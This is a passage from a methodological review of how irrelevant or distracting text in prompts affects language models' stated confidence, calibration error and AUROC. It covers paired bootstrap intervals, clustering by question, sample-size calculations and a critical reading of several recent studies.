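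1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the experiment, allowing repeats. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep both versions of every question drawn, with their answers and confidence scores.
3. Calculate the ECE and AUROC of each version, using the same bin edges throughout.
4. Subtract the clean values from the distractor values and record the differences.
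5. Repeat the first four steps 2,000 times.
6. Sort the 2,000 differences for each metric and discard the lowest 50 and highest 50. The rest span the 95% interval.

Drawing the clean and distractor answers separately would break up the pairs and usually widen the interval. In the invented data, AUROC falls by 0.140, and separate draws would give an interval of about 0.09 to 0.19. The paired interval depends on how the confidence in each answer changed, which the invented data don't show and the published totals for a real study often don't either. Researchers should therefore release the results for each question.

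The bootstrap does not remove the small-sample bias in ECE. Roelofs and colleagues point out that resampling can estimate how much a measurement varies, but not how far it is wrong on average. The perfectly calibrated model in the earlier example has a true ECE of zero, but chance raises its average measured ECE on 100 questions to about 0.049. Bootstrap resamples keep these chance gaps and add a second round of sampling noise, so their ECE averages about 0.07. Because ECE cannot be negative, the interval will almost never include the true value of zero.

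Comparing two versions doesn't solve the problem. With 100 questions, the measured rise in ECE averages 0.060 when the true rise is 0.100, and the average over bootstrap resamples is even lower, at about 0.05. A narrow interval around 0.05 would be misleading.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, confirm that bootstrap intervals contain the true calibration error less often than they should, especially when the error is small. For squared ECE, they offer an alternative interval that is based on a bias-corrected estimate and can include zero. For a paired comparison, the simplest protection is to use more questions. Reporting the change in the overconfidence gap, which doesn't have this bias, also helps.

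### Repeated runs, several distractors and several models

An experiment with 50 questions and 20 runs of each version produces 1,000 pairs of answers, but these contain much less information than pairs from 1,000 different questions would. If a distractor is harmful on one question, the harm will tend to appear in all 20 runs of that question, but those runs provide little evidence about its effect on other questions.

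Suppose a distractor lowers accuracy by 5 points on average, but its effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. Suppose also that the randomness of the model's answers adds a variance of 0.10 to the difference between one clean answer and one distractor answer. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each version, the standard error is:

standard error = √((0.30² + 0.10 / *K*) / *n*)

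| Design | Standard error in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, 1 run each | 1.4 | 2.3 to 7.7 |
| 50 questions, 20 runs each | 4.4 | −3.5 to 13.5 |
| 50 questions, 200 runs each | 4.3 | −3.3 to 13.3 |

Treating the 1,000 pairs in the second row as independent would give the interval in the first row, which is less than a third of the correct width and wrongly excludes zero. Ten times as many runs would barely narrow the correct interval, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 50 questions.

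The remedy is to cluster by question, treating all responses to one question as a single unit. For accuracy or high-confidence errors, the researcher can average each question's runs and apply the paired formula to the 50 averages. For ECE and AUROC, the bootstrap should draw whole questions, keeping every run and distractor for each. Questions that share a passage or template belong in one cluster. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

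Repeated runs are still useful when prediction noise is larger than the differences between questions, which Wang found was typical in comparisons between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that would usually be significant fell from 8 points with one answer per problem to between 2 and 4 points with many answers per problem. These results cover only correctness, so a pilot experiment should check whether they also hold for high-confidence errors.

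Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. For example, the model may always get a question right that it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it would otherwise get right 40% of the time.

Using several distractors per question shows whether a result depends on one unlucky choice of text. If each question has its own distractors, the confidence interval only needs to account for clustering by question. If every question gets the same ten texts, the interval should also account for the choice of texts, or the conclusion should be limited to those ten. Zhang and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling questions while keeping all ten random texts, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would vary with ten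 others.

When a study tests several models, the right way to cluster standard errors depends on the claim. Clustering by question is enough for a claim about one model, but a claim about language models in general also requires clustering by model, because the models are a sample too and each may have its own weaknesses. Akimitsu's standard error of 2.7 points for GERB comes from clustering both ways. Treating the 45,402 responses as independent would have given about 0.5 points.

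Clustered standard errors can be too small when there are few clusters, so Akimitsu also ran a wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly reverses the sign of the unexplained variation for all of a problem's results together. The resulting range for the loss of accuracy was 7.6 to 17.6 points. The five models tested are still not a good sample of all models, and this kind of check can't correct for that.

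Testing 38 models separately, each at a 5% significance level, would make about two appear affected by a harmless distractor by chance alone. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired analysis to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons.

### How many questions to ask

The number of questions needed to detect a rise in high-confidence errors depends on how many appear and how many disappear, not just on the difference. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a 2-point rise, and expects new high-confidence errors on 4% of questions and removed ones on 2%. The variance of the paired scores is 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02², or 0.0596. Miller's formula for the number of questions is then:

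*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0596 / 0.02² ≈ 1,170

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Other assumptions about the same 2-point rise change the answer considerably:

| New high-confidence errors | Removed high-confidence errors | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | About 780 |
| 4% | 2% | About 1,170 |
| 7% | 5% | About 2,350 |

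A small pilot can supply these percentages. The clean-against-clean control also helps by showing how many high-confidence errors appear or disappear without any distractor.

Running each question several times reduces the number of questions needed but usually increases the total number of responses. If two-thirds of the variance in the main example came from prediction noise, running each version five times would cut the number of questions from 1,170 to about 550 but raise the number of responses from 2,340 to about 5,500. Repeated runs therefore make sense when good questions are scarce, as with GERB's 60 hand-checked problems, but adding new questions is better when a program can generate them.

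With only 200 questions and a variance of about 0.06, the same formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if it is nearly 5 points or more. A study of that size that finds no significant change in high-confidence errors hasn't shown that the distractor is harmless, and it should report the interval so that readers can see how large an effect it might have missed.

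## What studies have found about confidence under irrelevant context

Few studies have compared a model's confidence on the same questions with and without irrelevant text, and their results conflict on whether confidence rises or falls. Most of the studies in earlier sections can't resolve this, because Zhang and colleagues measured only correctness, Akimitsu's models rated each problem's difficulty without solving it, and Han and colleagues used misleading documents.

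Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NAACL*, ran the most direct test. They studied systems that search a collection of documents and add passages from it to the prompt. The clean prompt contained a question and one passage with the correct answer. The distractor prompt added two passages on unrelated subjects. The models reasoned step by step, then wrote an answer and a confidence rating from 0% to 100%.

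Average stated confidence rose for both models in this comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Liu and colleagues plot this rise rather than stating its size, but they tabulate ECE and AUROC with the correct passage placed first, second or third among the three. These are the averages over the three positions:

| Model | Question set | ECE, clean | ECE, distractor | AUROC, clean | AUROC, distractor |
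|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Natural Questions | 0.139 | 0.195 | 0.688 | 0.556 |
| Llama | HotpotQA | 0.117 | 0.197 | 0.693 | 0.527 |
| Llama | StrategyQA | 0.046 | 0.110 | 0.679 | 0.567 |
| Llama | Bamboogle | 0.071 | 0.150 | 0.675 | 0.546 |
| DeepSeek | Natural Questions | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.576 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek | HotpotQA | 0.144 | 0.155 | 0.567 | 0.559 |
| DeepSeek | StrategyQA | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.719 | 0.731 |
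| DeepSeek | Bamboogle | 0.079 | 0.088 | 0.750 | 0.559 |

Llama's calibration and error detection got worse on all four sets. With the irrelevant passages, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.57, so its confidence was nearly useless for finding errors. The effect on DeepSeek was much weaker. Its ECE rose by less than 0.02 on every set, and its AUROC hardly changed on three of them. Its average loss of AUROC came entirely from Bamboogle, the smallest set.

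### How reliable the changes are

Liu and colleagues give 95% intervals of ±0.035 for the three sets of 800 questions and ±0.08 for Bamboogle's 150. If the two versions were independent samples, a change would have to exceed about 0.05 on the larger sets, or 0.11 on Bamboogle, to be distinguishable from noise. All of Llama's changes on the larger sets exceed these thresholds. Of DeepSeek's changes, only the fall in AUROC on Bamboogle does.

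The fall of 0.19 in AUROC on Bamboogle is doubtful, because the reported intervals are probably too narrow for AUROC. The intervals are the same for ECE and AUROC, and they almost exactly match the widest possible interval for a simple percentage, 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*). But the noise in AUROC depends on how many answers are wrong. If a model got 90% of Bamboogle right, it would make only 15 errors, and a standard approximation gives an interval of about ±0.14 for an AUROC of 0.6, so a fall of 0.19 between two such measurements could be chance. With 80 errors among 800 answers, the interval would be about ±0.06, so Llama's falls of 0.11 to 0.17 on the larger sets would still be unlikely to be chance.

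The paper's text summarises the effect differently. It says that AUROC fell by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for DeepSeek, averaged over Natural Questions and Bamboogle, without saying whether these are percentage points or relative changes. The tabulated values for the same two sets don't settle it:

| Model | Fall given in the text | Fall in points, from the tables | Relative fall, from the tables |
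|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8.6% | 13.1 | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek | 15.7% | 9.6 | 14.5% |

Llama's figure is closer to the fall in points, and DeepSeek's is closer to the relative fall. Liu and colleagues use percentages in both senses elsewhere in the paper. They give the benefit of their training method with one search tool as 39.0% in one place, which is the relative reduction in ECE, and as 19.1% in another, which is the reduction in points. They shuffled the passages in their main experiments, so those results needn't match the tables exactly, but the tabulated values are safer to use because their meaning is clear.

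### What might have changed Llama's confidence

The charts and tables for this comparison include average confidence, ECE and AUROC, but not accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the rise in Llama's ECE came from higher confidence and how much from additional errors. They also don't include the number of high-confidence errors, although a researcher with the individual answers could count them easily.

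Confidence may have risen and AUROC fallen because the irrelevant passages led the model to report 100% confidence more often. That would raise average confidence and give more right and wrong answers the same score, which would pull AUROC towards 0.5. Counting the ties between right and wrong answers would show whether this happened.

Liu and colleagues suggest that extra information in the prompt gives models false certainty, even when it is irrelevant. But the length of the added text, or having three passages instead of one, could explain the results about as well as the content. The two added passages roughly tripled the amount of passage text, and the study had no version with neutral filler. Passages that were on topic but didn't answer the question also had a similar effect to unrelated ones. Llama's average ECE over the four sets was 0.093 in the clean version, 0.142 with on-topic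 passages and 0.163 with unrelated ones. DeepSeek's was 0.108, 0.131 and 0.121.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the irrelevant passages. This let the researchers match the passages in length to the correct one, but real search tools return messier text, which may be easier or harder to ignore. The published prompt for these passages seems to be the wrong one, because it asks for three passages that support the correct answer.

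This is probably a mistake in the appendix, not in the experiment. The paper says elsewhere that each request produced five passages, and one of its examples pairs a question about the Paris Agreement with a passage about sourdough bread. Passages that supported the correct answer should also have improved calibration, not damaged it.

### Irrelevant passages without a correct one

Another of the study's conditions gave Llama three irrelevant passages and no correct one. Liu and colleagues also tested the model with no passages at all, as part of a different analysis. Together, these results suggest that irrelevant text can also make confidence more useful:

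| Question set | ECE, no passages | ECE, three irrelevant passages | AUROC, no passages | AUROC, three irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.515 | 0.293 | 0.666 | 0.776 |
| HotpotQA | 0.640 | 0.227 | 0.636 | 0.772 |
| StrategyQA | 0.200 | 0.345 | 0.524 | 0.554 |
| Bamboogle | 0.796 | 0.225 | 0.523 | 0.851 |

An ECE of 0.796 on Bamboogle means the model was usually confident and usually wrong. For the ECE to fall to 0.225, accuracy must have risen by more than 50 points or confidence must have fallen substantially. Irrelevant passages are unlikely to have raised accuracy that much, so confidence probably fell, possibly because none of the passages supported the model's answer.

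The two conditions weren't designed as a pair. The prompt with no passages apparently asked for an answer directly, while the study's usual prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. That difference probably explains only a small part of the change, because asking for reasoning lowered Llama's average ECE by only about 0.05 in prompts with passages from a search. StrategyQA is an exception, since its ECE rose.

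If this interpretation is right, irrelevant text seems to raise a model's confidence when it appears with a passage that answers the question, and to lower confidence when it appears alone.

### Telling or training models to ignore the text

Liu and colleagues also tried to make models' confidence less sensitive to poor passages. They wrote three rules for a model to follow:

- If passages contradict one another, answer from memory and state a confidence that reflects this.
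- If only one passage answers the question, use it and ignore the rest.
- If no passage answers the question, answer from memory.

They first put these rules in the prompt. They then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 2,000 responses that followed the rules, a method the paper calls both NAACL and NOVA. The test questions came with mixtures of correct, contradictory, on-topic and unrelated passages. These are the averages over the four models:

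| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.296 | 0.73 |

Putting the rules in the prompt lowered ECE for all four models but also lowered AUROC for three. Fine-tuning improved both measures for every model. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points for three models and fell by about 5 points for Llama.

The second rule is the most relevant to distractors. To estimate its contribution, Liu and colleagues kept the ordinary responses to most questions and substituted the fine-tuned model's only where exactly one passage answered the question. ECE over all questions fell from 0.411 to 0.377 for Llama and from 0.366 to 0.346 for Qwen2.5-7B. These results don't show whether irrelevant text still changes the fine-tuned models' confidence. A test of that would have to give them the same questions with and without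 the irrelevant passages.

### Rising uncertainty on NoisyBench

In contrast, Lee and colleagues report that the entropy of the models' output rose as they added more distracting text, which they interpret as lower confidence. The result comes from their work on NoisyBench, which covers eleven data sets on reasoning, alignment, tool use and answering questions from documents.

All seven models they tested scored lower on average with each type of added text:

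| Added text | Smallest relative loss | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 7.6% | 15.2% | 64.2% |
| Unrelated chat history | 16.1% | 19.6% | 29.2% |
| On-topic passages | 30.3% | 38.3% | 80.6% |

The largest losses partly reflect how Lee and colleagues averaged the eleven scores. They used the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so a score near zero pulls the average down. With on-topic passages, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on a shop customer-service test. Its harmonic mean over all eleven sets fell from 32.4 to 6.3, which is the 80.6% loss. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. With random documents, the same model lost 64% by the harmonic mean and 25% by the ordinary average.

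The paper also overstates the effect of random text in one place. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 94.0% to 90.0% with random documents and to 60.5% with on-topic passages. The paper cites the drop to 60.5% as evidence that random distractors are enough to make models misaligned.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

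entropy = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over the possible tokens)

If one token has a probability of 95% and another has 5%, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If both have 50%, it is 1 bit. Each token in a response has its own entropy, and these values are usually averaged to get a figure for the whole response.

Such an average can rise while the model becomes more certain of its answer. Suppose a response has 99 tokens of reasoning and one token of answer, and a distractor has these effects:

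| | Clean | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the reasoning tokens | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the answer token | 95% | 99% |
| Entropy of the answer token | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Average entropy of the response | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The figures are made up, but the pattern is plausible. A distractor gives a model more ways to continue its reasoning, but once the model has reached a conclusion, its confidence in the answer can still be close to 100%.

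An average over all responses also mixes right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether the errors became easier or harder to catch.

### Confidence when the model sees only irrelevant text

*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* tests Laya, a model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each of several listed options. By default, Laya reads at most 512 tokens, including the question and options, and ignores the rest without warning. The researchers put a short text that determined the answer inside a long document of irrelevant sentences, sometimes beyond the point where Laya stopped reading.

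| Position of the deciding text | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Within the part that the model read | 38.5% | 0.57 |
| Beyond it | 26.4% | 0.57 |

When the model saw only irrelevant sentences, it did no better than guessing, which would have scored 27.0%. Its mean confidence was the same as when it saw the text that determined the answer, so the overconfidence gap widened from about 0.19 to 0.31 solely because accuracy fell. Confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing the two conditions (AUROC 0.50).

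Fine-tuning on long documents raised accuracy to 68% when the prompt included the text needed to answer, but the fine-tuned model still gave confident wrong answers when the prompt contained only irrelevant text. In those cases, 59% of its answers passed a confidence cut-off of 0.9, and 65% of the answers that passed were wrong, so about 38% of the requests with only irrelevant text got a high-confidence wrong answer.

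The second condition removes the information needed to answer, so these rates don't measure the effect of a distractor. A model given only irrelevant sentences should be much less confident, but Laya wasn't. Llama's confidence, by contrast, probably fell when none of its passages contained the answer. However, Llama could respond that the passages didn't help, while Laya has to divide its probability among the listed options.

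The study also moved the deciding text within the part that the model could read. The original model's accuracy was 60% when this text came first and 38% when 100 tokens of office notices preceded it. A larger reading limit of 2,048 tokens didn't prevent this loss. The documents were all synthetic and a language model supplied the correct answers, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary documents.

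### Token uncertainty with correct and misleading passages

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, measured uncertainty with no passage, a correct passage and a misleading one. They sampled 15 answers to each question in each condition from three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. For the *K* tokens with the highest logits, it is:

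uncertainty = *K* / (sum of the *K* logits + *K*)

Correct passages reduced uncertainty on questions that the models had mostly got wrong without them. Misleading passages made the models mostly wrong on many questions they had mostly got right, and uncertainty stayed low. This is good evidence that false claims can produce confident errors, but none of the three conditions tested irrelevant text.

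The closest case is a single example in which Qwen2.5-7B is asked who the US president is. Applying the formula to the five logits shown gives an uncertainty of 0.045 for the question alone, 0.051 with a neutral sentence and 0.033 with a false claim. The neutral sentence is an instruction to think about who won the 2024 election, so it is closer to a hint than to a distractor. Adding it also changed the most likely first word from "Joe" to "I", so the higher uncertainty may reflect the many ways to begin a sentence rather than doubt about the answer.

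### Do the results conflict?

A fall in average confidence doesn't rule out an increase in confident errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in both versions, with these invented results:

| Confidence | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Distractor, right | Distractor, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 76 | 24 |

When the distractor is added, mean confidence falls from 0.89 to 0.78 and AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.55, but high-confidence errors rise from 2 to 10. The model becomes less sure of many right answers and more sure of some wrong ones, and the mean falls because the decreases outweigh the increases. A researcher who reported only mean confidence might conclude that the distractor had made the model suitably cautious.

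The rising entropy on NoisyBench is therefore compatible with the poorer error detection that Liu and colleagues found for Llama. The remaining disagreement is about the average, since stated confidence rose in one study and certainty fell in the other. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Liu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | Two unrelated passages | Increasing amounts of distracting text |
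| Other text in the prompt | A passage with the correct answer | Varies by task, and many tasks need no passage |
| Score | Confidence stated by the model | Entropy of the model's output |
| Tasks | Short factual questions | Also mathematics, science, alignment and tool use |
| Models | Two open models with 8 billion parameters | Seven models on the benchmark as a whole, from 4 billion parameters up to Gemini 2.5 Pro |

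The difference in scores could be a sufficient explanation by itself. In *Not One Belief*, token probabilities and stated confidence often moved in opposite directions on the same question, so a model's output could become more uncertain while its stated confidence rose. The presence of a correct passage is another plausible explanation, because Llama's confidence seems to have risen when irrelevant passages accompanied a correct one and fallen when they appeared without one. The effect of model size is harder to judge because Liu and colleagues left out larger models due to the cost of fine-tuning, and proprietary models because they couldn't fine-tune them or access their internal states.

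Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which anyone can download. Researchers could therefore record its stated confidence and its entropy for the same responses, with and without a correct passage in the prompt, to see which of these differences between the studies matters.
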